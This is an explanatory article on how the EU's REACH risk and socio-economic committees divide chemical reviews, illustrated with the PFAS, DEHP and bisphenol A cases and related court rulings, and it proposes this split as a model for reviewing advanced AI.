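# The European Chemicals Agency's separate risk and socio-economic committees as a model for reviewing AI

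## What are the two committees, and why are there two?

REACH is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals. Its formal name is Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006, and the initials stand for the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. The EU adopted it in December 2006 and created the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), in Helsinki, to run it. When the EU considers limiting or permitting a dangerous substance, two expert committees write ECHA's opinions. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) advises on the danger to people and the environment, and the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) advises on costs, benefits and alternatives. The European Commission then decides, together with the member states. Anyone designing a review of advanced AI systems faces a similar choice about whether the experts who judge a danger should also weigh what society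 would lose by avoiding it.

### The basic terms

DEHP is an oily liquid that manufacturers mix into PVC to soften it. For decades they used it in vinyl flooring, cable sheathing and shower curtains. Its **hazard**, meaning its capacity to cause harm regardless of exposure, is that it can damage fertility and the unborn child. Its **risk** is the likelihood and severity of that harm given how much people take in. A soft PVC toy in a child's mouth poses a much higher risk than a sealed drum of DEHP, although the hazard is the same.

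A **restriction** is an EU-wide ban or limit on making, selling or using a substance, which a member state or ECHA proposes. For example, the EU limits DEHP in the soft plastic of toys to 0.1% by weight. Under **authorisation**, by contrast, the EU lists a substance of very high concern, and using it after a set date is unlawful without permission, which companies must apply for and which usually runs for a limited time. DEHP is also on that list, and recyclers of old soft PVC containing DEHP applied to keep processing the material.

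### The questions before each committee

| | Restriction | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | Do people or the environment face a risk at real exposures, and would the proposed limit reduce it? | How large is the risk from this use, and do the applicant's safety measures work? |
| SEAC | What would the limit cost, what would it bring, and what could replace the substance? | What does society gain from continued use, and is there a suitable alternative? |
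| Commission and member states | Is the risk unacceptable, and should the EU act? | Should the company get permission, and on what conditions? |

RAC judges hazard alone, without considering exposure, in only one of its jobs, which is giving opinions on how to classify and label substances under a separate regulation. Its remit on restrictions and authorisations is much wider, so the common description of RAC as judging hazard and SEAC as judging everything else doesn't fit that work.

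Whoever proposes a restriction must show that it is effective, practical and possible to monitor, according to a note to ECHA's Management Board on the role of the committees (ECHA, 2016). An effective measure targets the exposures that cause the risk, can reduce that risk to an acceptable level within a reasonable period, and is proportional to it. A practical measure is one that companies can implement and authorities can enforce. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) checks the exposure estimates and whether the measure would reduce the risk. It also considers whether inspectors could enforce the measure, with advice from the Forum, ECHA's network of national enforcement authorities. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) assesses proportionality, which means whether the costs are reasonable in relation to the risk removed.

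RAC has a wide remit because the drafters of REACH gave it the tasks of two earlier bodies: a technical committee that judged whether a substance posed a risk, and a working group that judged the strategies for reducing that risk. SEAC had no predecessor. Before REACH, Commission officials drafted the restriction and wrote the impact assessment themselves.

Part of the reason there are two committees is that the Commission normally has to assess the impact of any significant measure before proposing it. In 2008, Commission officials asked the internal Impact Assessment Board whether REACH restrictions needed the same treatment. The board replied that its involvement was unnecessary because SEAC would be the main check on the quality of the economic analysis and Commission departments would examine it afterwards. ECHA concluded that the analysis in the restriction proposal and SEAC's opinion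 together in effect replace a separate Commission impact assessment. Work once done inside the Commission, which decides on restrictions, had moved to a committee that publishes its reasoning.

The two committees are separate, but SEAC's work depends partly on RAC's conclusions. If RAC agrees that an applicant for authorisation has the risk under adequate control, SEAC concentrates on whether suitable alternatives exist. If RAC does not agree, SEAC must also address whether the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk, because Article 60(4) of REACH then allows the Commission to grant authorisation only if they do and no suitable alternative is available. SEAC's standard wording for a restriction likewise refers to the risks "as concluded by RAC". The members who draft the opinions, called rapporteurs, work with their counterparts on the other committee because both need to know how much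 of a substance reaches people.

### Both committees advise

ECHA wrote its 2016 note because of a dispute over the DEHP recyclers' application. The committees delivered their opinion in October 2014. RAC found that the applicants had not demonstrated adequate control, because their data on workers' exposure did not cover the broad range of uses they had applied for. It recommended a short review period. SEAC concluded that authorising the use "would be proportional", and its general considerations included the political and societal incentive to promote recycling.

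In November 2015 the European Parliament passed a resolution on the Commission's draft decision to grant the authorisation. Members objected, among other things, that ECHA's committees were getting involved in policy and doing the applicants' work. ECHA replied that neither committee is designed to make policy judgements, and that SEAC's economic analysis supports a decision without replacing it. It denied that the committees do applicants' work, saying they run their own calculations only to verify what applicants submit. But it accepted that the recycling remark could look inconsistent with a scientific role, and it called the wording on proportionality inappropriate.

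By ECHA's interpretation, SEAC should take no position on proportionality in authorisation cases. Instead, SEAC uses a standard wording to state that it has no reservations that would change the validity of the applicant's own conclusion that benefits outweigh risks. This comes close to endorsing the conclusion. A member of the public reading the opinion on the recyclers could hardly have checked that conclusion, because the confidential version of their economic analysis ran to 82 pages and the public version to five. ECHA later changed its application format so that the essential information in new applications is public.

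For restrictions, SEAC does give a view on proportionality, but only in the narrow sense of comparing costs and benefits. Bisphenol A, for example, was used to coat the thermal paper of till receipts, and RAC found a risk to the unborn children of pregnant cashiers who handled receipts all day. SEAC judged the proposed restriction unlikely to be proportionate, but added that there might be favourable "distributional and affordability considerations". Although the total costs exceeded the estimated benefits, the costs would be spread thinly over many people, while the harm fell on a small group of workers. Cost-benefit analysis does not determine how much weight to give that difference. The Commission and the member states decided the matter by adopting the restriction in December 2016.

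Experts on risk and experts on economics each give an opinion, and an institution with political responsibility can depart from either one. ECHA and the Commission anticipated that the two opinions could support different decisions, and designed the opinion formats so that the Commission and member states could see why.

### The American origin of the separation

The standard reference for keeping such questions apart is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a report that the US National Research Council published in 1983 and that people in the field call the Red Book. Congress had asked for the study amid complaints that federal agencies let policy preferences colour their science. The Council's committee defined risk assessment as the use of the available facts to describe the health effects of exposure to something hazardous. It divided the work into four steps:

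- identifying the hazard;
- estimating how the response changes with the dose;
- estimating exposure;
- combining these into a description of the risk.

Risk management was the term for the next step, in which an agency weighs its options and chooses one, considering engineering, economic, social and political concerns as well as the science.

The committee wanted agencies to keep this distinction clear in their thinking and documents, but not to move risk assessment into a separate organisation. It thought the main problem with risk assessment was limited and uncertain knowledge, which reorganisation would not fix, and that assessors and managers needed to talk to each other.

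European lawmakers went further and divided the work between institutions. From 2002, food law gave scientific assessment to a new agency, the European Food Safety Authority, and left management to the Commission and member states. REACH added an expert committee for economics, which neither the 1983 scheme nor the food agency has. The Red Book had placed economic concerns on the management side, together with politics. REACH separates the two, so that economists estimate a measure's costs and benefits before anybody with a political mandate decides whether it is worth it. RAC also does work that the Red Book would class as management, because judging whether a proposed limit would work and whether inspectors could enforce it is an evaluation of policy options.

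### The objection from value judgements

The classic objection to any such scheme is that risk assessment contains value judgements from the start. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the general argument in 1953. No evidence proves a hypothesis outright, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly ask for more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Heather Douglas applied this argument to toxicology in 2000. Different pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers from a dioxin study and counted different numbers of tumours. Before a policymaker receives any number, somebody has to decide whether to count doubtful cases as cancer and raise more false alarms, or leave them out and miss more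 real dangers.

The Red Book lists dozens of points at which the science doesn't settle a question and an assessor must choose among plausible assumptions, such as whether to count benign tumours or how to extrapolate from large doses in animals to small doses in people. It recommends that agencies write guidelines in advance, so that these choices are public and the same from case to case, and nobody can adjust them to reach a wanted result on a particular substance. ECHA's committees work in much this way. They have published notes on how they set reference values and dose-response curves, how they assess whether an alternative is economically feasible, and how they recommend the length of a permit. ECHA prepared these notes in close cooperation with the Commission. The Commission, which decides on permits, therefore influences the method, but at a stage when no particular company's permit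 depends on it.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a different reply in 1956. He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and leave it to others to act. This is good advice for writing an opinion, and ECHA asks for something similar when it says economic analyses must state their assumptions and uncertainties. But it does not fully answer Douglas, because the pathologists she describes had to choose before anyone could calculate a probability.

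The objection therefore shows that the work does not divide into facts for RAC and values for the Commission. One of the tests for a restriction is whether it would bring the risk down to an "acceptable" level, and measurement cannot determine what is acceptable. SEAC's work also rests on values, because putting a price on illness means choosing whose willingness to pay to count, and the aim of raising total welfare is an ethical position. There is still a more modest case for the division. Experts will make some value judgements whatever the structure, but whether to accept a known risk for a known benefit is a separate and larger decision. Voters can hold someone responsible for that decision only if it has not already been made inside a technical opinion.

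### Who sits on the committees

Under Article 85 of REACH, each member state may nominate people for either committee. ECHA's Management Board, on which every member state has a seat, appoints one or two of each country's nominees. Members serve renewable three-year terms. Many work for national authorities or public institutes, which continue to pay their salaries. ECHA pays members or their employers for services such as acting as rapporteur. Each committee tries to reach consensus. If it fails, its opinion gives the majority and minority positions, with the reasons for each.

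The states that take the final vote on a restriction therefore also pick the experts who advise on it. REACH forbids governments to give committee members instructions that conflict with their tasks. Members must publish a declaration of interests every year and declare any further interests at each meeting, and they may not vote on items in which they have an interest. Such rules detect shareholdings and consultancy work better than they detect loyalty to a ministry.

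The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text dated 22 July, would move the rules on ECHA out of REACH and into a separate law. Nomination would become mandatory, with each member state putting forward one candidate for each committee and up to three more if it wishes. The article on membership does not limit how many candidates the Management Board may appoint. Nominees would not have to be nationals of the nominating country or civil servants. ECHA would have to help governments find candidates if they ask, which suggests that qualified people are scarce. Members could not seek or take instructions from any government or other body, and the Management Board would have to adopt arrangements for handling reports of undue pressure. ECHA could withhold payment from members who do not do the work.

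The text also provides for expedited opinions, which a committee could adopt without plenary discussion under certain conditions, for instance when a working group has already prepared the opinion. This should save time on routine files, though members outside the working group would lose the meeting at which they could challenge the draft. SEAC would also start contributing to decisions on biocides, such as disinfectants and pest-control products, when an exemption for an otherwise unacceptable substance may depend on socio-economic considerations.

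The Commission sent its proposal to the Parliament and the Council on 9 July 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The Parliament's environment committee backed its own version in April 2026 by 58 votes to 4. Two groups on the right had tabled amendments that would have let almost any stakeholder request a review of ECHA's opinions on restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs call for modernisation of structure of European Chemicals Agency*. The July text's articles on the committees contain no such right. The full Parliament adopted its amendments by 526 votes to 56, with 69 abstentions, and sent the file back for negotiation, according to the European Parliament's *European Chemicals Agency and amending regulations*. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 30 June, as Πιτσιλλούδης (2026) reported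 for the Cyprus News Agency in *Προσωρινή συμφωνία ΕΕ για ενίσχυση του Ευρωπαϊκού Οργανισμού Χημικών Προϊόντων*. The member states' ambassadors endorsed the final wording on 22 July, but the Parliament and the Council still had to adopt it formally. It is unconfirmed whether they had done so by early December 2026, so it is safer to assume for now that the membership rules in REACH still apply.

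## How does one case pass through both committees?

A public authority proposes a restriction when it wants to limit a substance, while a company applies for an authorisation when it wants to keep using one. RAC and SEAC check the evidence of whichever party makes the request, so thin evidence on exposure counts against either party.

Both procedures look stable for now. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) reports that the Commission has dropped its plan for a comprehensive revision of REACH, a decision that became known in the Parliament's environment committee on 27 April 2026. The version of the new ECHA law that the Council of the EU circulated in July would leave the REACH articles on restrictions and authorisations unchanged.

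### From dossier to vote

*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the legal text of REACH, sets out the restriction procedure in Articles 68 to 73. The procedure begins with a dossier in the format of Annex XV. A member state can choose to write one. ECHA writes one if the Commission asks, or if ECHA finds that a substance on the authorisation list still poses a poorly controlled risk in finished articles. While one authority is preparing a dossier on a substance, no other may start its own.

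| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dossier | Member state or ECHA | 12 months from the notice of intention or the Commission's request |
| Check that the dossier meets Annex XV | RAC and SEAC | 30 days; if it fails, the author has 60 days from receiving the reasons to repair it |
| Consultation on the dossier | Anyone with an interest | 6 months from its publication |
| Opinion on risk | RAC | 9 months from the dossier's publication |
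| Consultation on SEAC's draft opinion | Anyone with an interest | 60 days from the draft's publication |
| Final opinion on costs and benefits | SEAC | 12 months from the dossier's publication, plus up to 90 days in one situation |
| Draft restriction | Commission | 3 months from SEAC's opinion |
| Vote | Member states | At least 45 days after they receive the draft |

The deadline for a dossier is shorter when the Commission has approved a member state's emergency national action. The dossier is then due within three months of the approval, according to ECHA's *Handling restriction proposals under REACH* (2023).

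SEAC drafts its opinion while RAC is still working on its own. The 60 days for comments on SEAC's draft must fit within the twelve months, so SEAC has to agree the draft around month nine or ten, about when RAC adopts its opinion. RAC's opinion gets no second consultation. A company that notices a wrong exposure estimate when reading SEAC's draft can still comment, but RAC will already have adopted its opinion. Firms with exposure data therefore have good reason to submit them in the first six months.

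ECHA may give SEAC up to 90 more days if RAC's opinion "diverges significantly from the restrictions suggested" in the dossier. Disagreement between the two committees is not a ground for more time. The extension makes sense if, for example, RAC has recommended a lower limit or struck out an exemption, because SEAC has then spent months costing a measure that RAC no longer supports. The six articles contain no extension for RAC, and none for a dossier that is simply very large.

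If SEAC misses its deadline, the Commission's three months start anyway, so a late committee cannot formally block a restriction. The timetable allows 15 months from the dossier's publication to the Commission's draft, or about 18 with the extension.

The Commission drafts an amendment to Annex XVII, the list of all REACH restrictions. It may depart from both opinions, but if its draft differs from the original proposal or does not take the opinions into account, it must attach a detailed explanation. Article 73 requires this explanation for a draft amendment but not for a decision to draft nothing. According to ECHA, the Commission announces a decision not to restrict in a communication in the Official Journal.

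National officials then vote on the draft by qualified majority, and the Parliament and the Council have three months to block it. REACH sets no deadline for the vote. One recent result is the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/859* (2026), adopted on 20 April, which restricts the carcinogen 2,4-dinitrotoluene in articles.

### The route without the committees

Article 68(2) lets the Commission skip nearly all of this, except the member states' vote, for some consumer uses. The substance must meet the criteria for either of the two highest categories of evidence that it causes cancer, damages the genes in egg or sperm cells, or harms reproduction. Consumers must also be able to come into contact with it by using it or products containing it. Articles 69 to 73 then do not apply, so nobody has to write an Annex XV dossier, RAC and SEAC give no opinions, and the Commission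 has no duty under Article 73 to explain departures from them.

The Commission took this route in 2018 to limit 33 substances in clothing, textiles and footwear. RAC may have been involved earlier, but only through its opinions on how to classify the hazards of such substances. For this group, the lawmakers in effect settled the trade-off in advance by accepting that a severe hazard within reach of consumers can justify a ban without a new calculation of risk and cost each time.

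### One opinion document, two sets of conclusions

Where the full procedure applies, both committees write into the same document. ECHA's *Opinion on an Annex XV dossier proposing restrictions* (2016) is the template for it and sets out which committee handles each part of the analysis. RAC alone assesses risk and SEAC alone assesses costs and benefits, but they share other parts. SEAC leads on whether action must be EU-wide, with RAC contributing, and RAC leads on practicality and monitoring. The template calls for a joint conclusion on overall proportionality, although the standard text of the final opinions assigns the weighing of costs and benefits to SEAC.

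Both committees review derogations, which are exemptions for particular uses. Suppose a dossier proposes banning a plasticiser but exempting second-hand goods. RAC assesses how much risk the exemption would leave in place, and SEAC assesses the economic reasons for it. Each committee must say clearly either whether it supports the exemption or that the evidence is too weak to evaluate it.

The template also contains a plan for the meetings at which members debate the draft:

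| Meeting | RAC | SEAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settles the hazard and opens discussion of exposure and risk | Settles the costs and opens discussion of benefits |
| 2 | Settles exposure and risk | Settles the benefits and opens discussion of proportionality |
| 3 | Settles derogations and adopts its opinion | Settles proportionality and derogations and agrees its draft |
| 4 | | Considers the comments on its draft and adopts its final opinion |

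SEAC can begin with costs because the price of reformulating a product depends little on how toxic the old ingredient was. The benefits of a restriction are largely avoided harm, so SEAC needs RAC's work on exposure before it can estimate them. Under this plan the two committees settle exposure and benefits in the same round of meetings, which leaves SEAC little time to react if RAC changes its estimate late.

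Under the template's standard conclusions, if RAC supports a restriction, SEAC may agree, agree with changes, or find that the measure is not appropriate once it considers the economic impact. If RAC does not support the restriction, the wording for SEAC is that it "has no basis to support the proposed restriction". SEAC can therefore disagree when RAC supports a restriction, as it did over bisphenol A in till receipts, but the template does not let it support one that RAC has rejected, because without an established risk there is no benefit for economists to weigh.

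### The two routes to an authorisation

Article 60 of REACH, *Granting of authorisations* (2016), provides two routes to an authorisation. If the applicant shows adequate control of the risk, the Commission must grant the authorisation. Otherwise, the Commission may grant it only if the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

| | Adequate control | Benefits outweigh risk |
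|---|---|---|
| RAC | Does exposure stay below the safe level? | How large is the remaining risk, and do the safety measures work? |
| SEAC | Are there alternatives, and if so, is the plan for switching credible? | Are there suitable alternatives, and what would society lose if the use stopped? |
| Commission | Must grant | May grant if both conditions hold |

For many substances, toxicologists can derive a level of exposure below which they expect no harm. RAC divides the estimated exposure by that level, and if the ratio is above 1, the risk is not adequately controlled. If workers breathe in 2 milligrams a day and the safe level is 4, the ratio is 0.5 and the risk is adequately controlled. This method can in principle be applied to DEHP's effects on fertility, which is why the recyclers could try to show adequate control and why their poor data on workers' exposure mattered so much.

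Some substances cannot take this route. For non-threshold substances, such as some carcinogens, scientists cannot set a safe dose to compare with exposure. The law also excludes substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things, if they are also toxic or if they persist and build up to an extreme degree. For all of these, the applicant has to argue from benefits and the lack of alternatives. This is the usual situation, because the great majority of uses are not adequately controlled, according to *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* (2021), a critique of how the EU grants permits by the environmental law charity ClientEarth.

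Both committees are also involved in assessing alternatives. A substitute is suitable only if switching to it would lower the overall risk and it is technically and economically feasible. RAC can compare the dangers of the old substance and the new one. SEAC examines whether the substitute works and is affordable.

Applications for authorisation follow a different timetable from restrictions, set by Article 64. RAC and SEAC both have ten months from the day ECHA receives the application to produce their draft opinions. Meanwhile ECHA publishes broad information on the use and invites outsiders to describe alternatives, because an applicant has little reason to look hard for a substitute that would lose it the permit. ECHA sends both drafts to the applicant, who has two months to submit written arguments. The committees then have two months to adopt final opinions, and the Commission has three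 more to draft a decision for the member states' vote. These deadlines add up to about a year and a half. The Parliament has no veto over authorisations, so its 2015 resolution on the DEHP recyclers could not stop the permit.

### What passes between the committees

The form in which RAC can express a risk varies from substance to substance, and it largely determines what SEAC can calculate.

A carcinogen without a threshold is often the easiest substance for SEAC to assess. RAC can use a dose-response curve, which relates exposure to the added chance of cancer. SEAC multiplies the added risk by the number of people exposed, puts a monetary value on each expected cancer case, and compares the total with the benefits of continued use.

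The ratio of exposure to a safe level is much less useful to an economist. A ratio of 3 means that people take in three times the safe amount, but it does not show how many will fall ill or how badly. ECHA's template also allows RAC to describe a risk qualitatively. SEAC can then calculate how many cases of illness a restriction would have to prevent to justify its cost. In an invented example, if a restriction would cost €10 million a year and society values each avoided case at €1 million, the restriction breaks even at ten avoided cases a year. The committees can then discuss whether ten cases is plausible, which is easier than estimating the actual number.

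Persistent substances need another method, because nobody can say how much harm a kilogram of a chemical that stays in the environment for decades will eventually do. RAC therefore treats emissions as a stand-in for risk, and SEAC calculates the cost of each kilogram of emissions avoided. To take invented figures again, a restriction that costs €20 million a year and prevents 10 tonnes of emissions a year costs €2,000 per kilogram. SEAC can compare this with the cost of earlier measures. Frans Oosterhuis and colleagues reviewed such measures in 2017 and found that authorities seldom rejected one as too expensive below about €1,000 per kilogram, and were likely to do so above €50,000. The range between those two figures is very wide. The comparison also assumes that all persistent substances are about equally harmful per kilogram, and a benchmark built from past decisions can only show whether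 a new decision is consistent with them.

When even this is impossible, SEAC relies on qualitative arguments. In the DEHP recyclers' case, it supported the permit partly on the basis of a "qualitative analysis", despite deficiencies in the applicants' own analysis of benefits, according to court papers on BAILII, a case-law database.

RAC has to report the uncertainties in its estimates alongside the estimates themselves. The restriction template has a section for these uncertainties after the estimate of risk, another for SEAC's uncertainties after the discussion of proportionality, and a place at the end where both are collected. The supporting evidence is in the background document, a revised version of the original dossier that both committees' rapporteurs update together with ECHA staff and the dossier's author.

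### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company applies to keep using a carcinogen that has no safe level. The substance reaches 200 workers, and RAC estimates that exposure during the permit period gives each of them an added cancer risk of 6 in 10,000.

- Expected cases: 200 × 0.0006 = 0.12
- Value of the harm, at €5 million a case: 0.12 × €5 million = €0.6 million
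- Benefit of continued use over the same period: €4 million

The benefit is nearly seven times the harm. If SEAC also finds no suitable alternative, the Commission may grant the permit. It must refuse if there is one, however much the benefit exceeds the harm.

Suppose the company measured the air on quiet days and exposure was really ten times higher. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, each worker's added risk is 0.006, the expected number of cases is 1.2, and the harm is €6 million. The harm now exceeds the benefit by €2 million, although SEAC's own economic work has not changed.

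SEAC can calculate how high the risk would have to be to change its conclusion. Harm equals benefit at 0.8 cases, so the conclusion holds unless RAC has underestimated the risk by a factor of more than about 6.7. The case for the permit is secure if RAC says its estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, but open if RAC says it could be wrong by a factor of ten. If RAC passes on only the central estimate, SEAC will report a comfortable margin without being able to tell whether RAC's uncertainty is large enough to eliminate it.

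The comparison also depends on how RAC expresses the uncertainty. Suppose it says there is a 10% chance that exposure was ten times higher and a 90% chance that the original estimate was right. The average harm is then 0.9 × €0.6 million plus 0.1 × €6 million, or €1.14 million, which is still well below the benefit. The average harm would exceed the benefit only if the chance of the tenfold error were above 63%. But if RAC can say only that the error is possible, and not how likely it is, nobody can calculate an average. The Commission and the member states then have to decide how much weight to give a bad but unquantified possibility.

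RAC can reduce the problem by recommending that the permit require the company to measure exposure properly. The committees can also recommend a shorter period before review. The company must apply for renewal at least 18 months before that period ends, and RAC can then replace the doubtful estimate with measurements from the 200 workers.

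## How well has the division worked?

The largest case the two committees have handled is a proposal to restrict PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances). These synthetic chemicals repel water and grease and withstand heat, so manufacturers use them in rain jackets, non-stick pans, medical devices and computer chips. They also break down extremely slowly, which is why they are called "forever chemicals". The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined the Union's record on PFAS in a special report, *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (November 2026). It reported that about 10,000 PFAS exist and that industry makes or uses more than 1,400 of them. People take them in mainly through food and water, and the possible effects include cancer and reduced fertility.

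### The PFAS timetable

Authorities used to restrict PFAS one at a time or in small groups. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), called that approach "impracticable and inadequate" for a class this large. Manufacturers can often replace a banned PFAS with a similar, unrestricted one. PFHxA, for example, came into wide use partly as a substitute for PFOA, a longer molecule of the same kind. In December 2019 Germany proposed restricting PFHxA, and the Commission adopted the restriction in September 2024.

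Authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway therefore proposed to restrict all uses of the whole PFAS class. They announced their intention in July 2021, and SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to *Universal PFAS Restriction* by the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific. *ECHA’s update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*, by ECHA officer de la Flor Tejero (2026), gives the main dates in between.

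| Step | Time the law allows | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Dossier, from the notice of intention | 12 months | 18 months, to January 2023 |
| RAC's opinion, from the start of consultation in March 2023 | 9 months | About 35 months, to 2 March 2026 |
| SEAC's final opinion, from the same start | 12 months, or 15 with an extension | About 44 months, to 19 November 2026 |
| Commission's draft, from SEAC's opinion | 3 months | Due by 19 February 2027 |

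Both committees took more than three times as long as the basic deadlines allow. The size of the dossier explains much of the delay. The first consultation drew more than 5,600 comments, and in June 2025 the five authorities published a rewritten dossier that covered eight more sectors, including military equipment, seals and printing. By then the committees had spent two years on PFAS manufacturing and the 14 sectors in the original proposal. Neither committee evaluated the new sectors in detail. ECHA decided that adding them would delay the opinions well beyond 2026, according to the National Law Review's *RAC and Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction with Targeted Derogations* (2026).

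A late opinion does not delay the Commission's deadline, so the Commission should have produced a draft by about mid-2024, but it waited for the opinions. The rule has little practical value in a case like this, because without the opinions the Commission would have had to defend a ban on thousands of substances without the analysis that is supposed to justify it.

A single dossier for the whole class may still be faster than restricting PFAS one at a time. The European Court of Auditors found that restricting one PFAS takes five years on average, so the committees finished reviewing about 10,000 substances in not much more time than the EU usually needs for one. The drawback was that no new PFAS restriction procedure began at EU level after the universal proposal. Several member states were unwilling to wait and adopted stricter national rules.

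### Where RAC and SEAC differed

RAC and SEAC both supported an EU-wide restriction, but they gave different answers on whether it should be a full ban.

| | RAC, final opinion, March 2026 | SEAC, draft opinion, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Generally the most effective option | Costs and benefits not sufficiently balanced |
| Derogations | Mean continued emissions, so they need extra controls | Needed where a ban would cost society more than it brings |
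| Extra controls on exempted uses | Labels, reporting and a PFAS management plan for each site | Supported in principle, but no conclusion on whether they are proportionate |
| Eight added sectors | No detailed evaluation | Temporary exemption for all uses until someone evaluates them |

RAC estimated that a comprehensive restriction could cut PFAS emissions by about 96% over 30 years, according to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026). A ban with exemptions would cut them less, because every exemption allows some emissions to continue. SEAC considered a different question, whether the last part of that reduction is worth its cost when some users have no substitute. The proposal contemplates exemptions of up to 12 years for such uses, for example in medical devices and semiconductors. The two opinions are therefore compatible, and a minister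 who reads both learns how much protection each exemption gives up and why SEAC thinks it may be justified.

The committees also influenced each other. RAC preferred a full ban but made an exception for certain protective equipment after SEAC proposed one, because workers without that equipment would face other dangers. It also accepted an exemption for spare parts, citing SEAC's point about supply, and asked for careful control of emissions from making and discarding the parts.

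The extra controls that RAC recommended to limit emissions from exempted uses were the weakest part of the joint result. SEAC could not tell whether they were worth their cost and doubted that inspectors could enforce some of them. RAC had adopted its opinion only eight days before SEAC agreed its draft. This problem comes from the division itself, because a committee that designs controls without having to estimate their cost can easily recommend more than the other committee has time to assess.

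ECHA's own summary made the difference between the two committees' opinions hard to see. It announced that both committees "support an EU-wide restriction, subject to specific derogations", as the National Law Review reported. That describes SEAC's position well, but RAC was much less supportive of these exemptions. It said that the decision-maker "may decide" to grant them and should then add controls. Most people will read only the press release, which limits the value of having two opinions.

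### From the opinions to a decision

The consultation on SEAC's draft closed on 25 May 2026 with 3,511 comments from 44 countries, including more than 1,000 from Germany and about 600 from Japan. SEAC had less than six months to deal with them, or about 20 comments a day. On 19 November it confirmed its support for a restriction. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reported that day that the new legislation was expected in early 2027. This fits the deadline for the Commission's draft, but the vote and scrutiny that follow will take longer. White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* forecasts adoption in 2027.

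The Commission now has to choose how many exemptions to allow and on what terms. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, wants few exemptions with strict time limits, and wants policymakers to apply the precautionary principle where evidence is missing, according to its statement *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026). Many manufacturers want more exemptions, especially for fluoropolymers, which are plastics used in seals and cable insulation. RAC recognised that evidence of harm from fluoropolymers themselves is limited, but pointed out that making and discarding them releases other PFAS.

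The restriction on microplastics shows how the Commission can settle a difference between the two committees. Artificial sports pitches shed the rubber granules that cushion them. The risk committee (RAC) preferred a ban on the granules after a transition period, because it doubted that fences and brushes would hold back enough of them. The socio-economic committee (SEAC) expressed no preference between a ban and containment, and said the choice depended on policy priorities. The system was designed to leave such choices to politicians, and in 2023 the Commission and the member states chose a ban with an eight-year transition.

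### What more than 100 applications showed

There are many more authorisation cases than restriction cases, and in authorisations the company asking for permission writes the economic analysis. *Benefit-Cost Analysis in EU Chemicals Legislation*, by Stavros Georgiou, Christoph Rheinberger and Matti Vainio (*Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, 2018), reviewed the early experience with more than 100 applications. All three worked at ECHA, so their account is informed but not independent.

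An applicant estimates the benefit of a permit by describing what it would do without one, such as closing a production line, moving it outside the EU or buying the finished part from abroad. The benefit is the cost the permit avoids, mostly lost profits, relocation expenses and the social cost of redundancies. The applicant then compares this with the monetary value assigned to the cases of illness.

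The first half of this calculation is easy to inflate. If a plating firm closed and lost €3 million of profit a year, but a competitor with a safer process took over its orders and earned €2 million, society would lose only €1 million a year. An applicant that counted only its own loss would report three times the true benefit. SEAC later published a note that limits how many years of lost profit an applicant may normally count, because over time competitors fill the gap and investors move their money elsewhere. The cost of redundancies is also easy to overstate, since most people who lose their jobs eventually find other work.

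The monetary value put on the risks is often very small, as in the worked example of the 200 workers, and almost any functioning business is worth more. Comparing benefits with risks therefore seldom stops an application. The Commission has refused very few applications, and it has usually followed the committees' advice on conditions and permit length, which is typically four, seven or twelve years.

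A high approval rate doesn't prove that the committees are lenient, because preparing an application is expensive. Companies with a good substitute tend to switch instead, so those that apply have the strongest reasons. But the pattern means that much depends on the other legal condition, that no suitable alternative exists. The EU courts found fault on that condition and on the quality of the exposure data.

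### What the courts required

DCC Maastricht, a pigment supplier, applied to keep selling two lead chromate pigments for uses such as industrial paint and road markings. SEAC broadly accepted that substitutes could not match the pigments' performance, but it did not rule out that substitutes might work for some of the uses. The Commission granted the permit in 2016, on the condition that customers use the pigments only where they needed that level of performance.

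Sweden challenged the decision in case T-837/16, and the General Court annulled it in March 2019. The judges reasoned that if the Commission had established that no alternatives existed, it would not have needed the condition telling customers to use the pigments only where nothing else would do. The company has to prove that there is no suitable alternative, and if more than negligible doubt remains after the examination, the Commission must refuse. The Commission may adopt the committees' reasoning, but it must first check that the reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant. In February 2021, in case C-389/19 P, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment but kept the permit in force until the Commission made a new decision.

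The chromium trioxide case concerned evidence of risk. Metal platers use this carcinogen to make hard, corrosion-resistant surfaces. A group of suppliers applied for a permit covering a very large number of customers' sites, and RAC recorded significant uncertainty about workers' exposure because the measurements did not adequately represent all those workplaces. The Commission still granted the permit in December 2020, but required better data to be collected. The European Parliament sued (case C-144/21), and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled most of the permit because the Commission could not authorise a use first and obtain the necessary evidence of its risk afterwards. The Court allowed the permit's effects to continue for up to a year.

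These rulings limit how the Commission can use permit conditions to deal with uncertainty. It can still require monitoring and a shorter review period, as the committees often recommend, but only to improve an assessment that is already adequate. When a committee writes that there is too little data to support a conclusion, the Commission has to resolve the doubt or refuse the permit.

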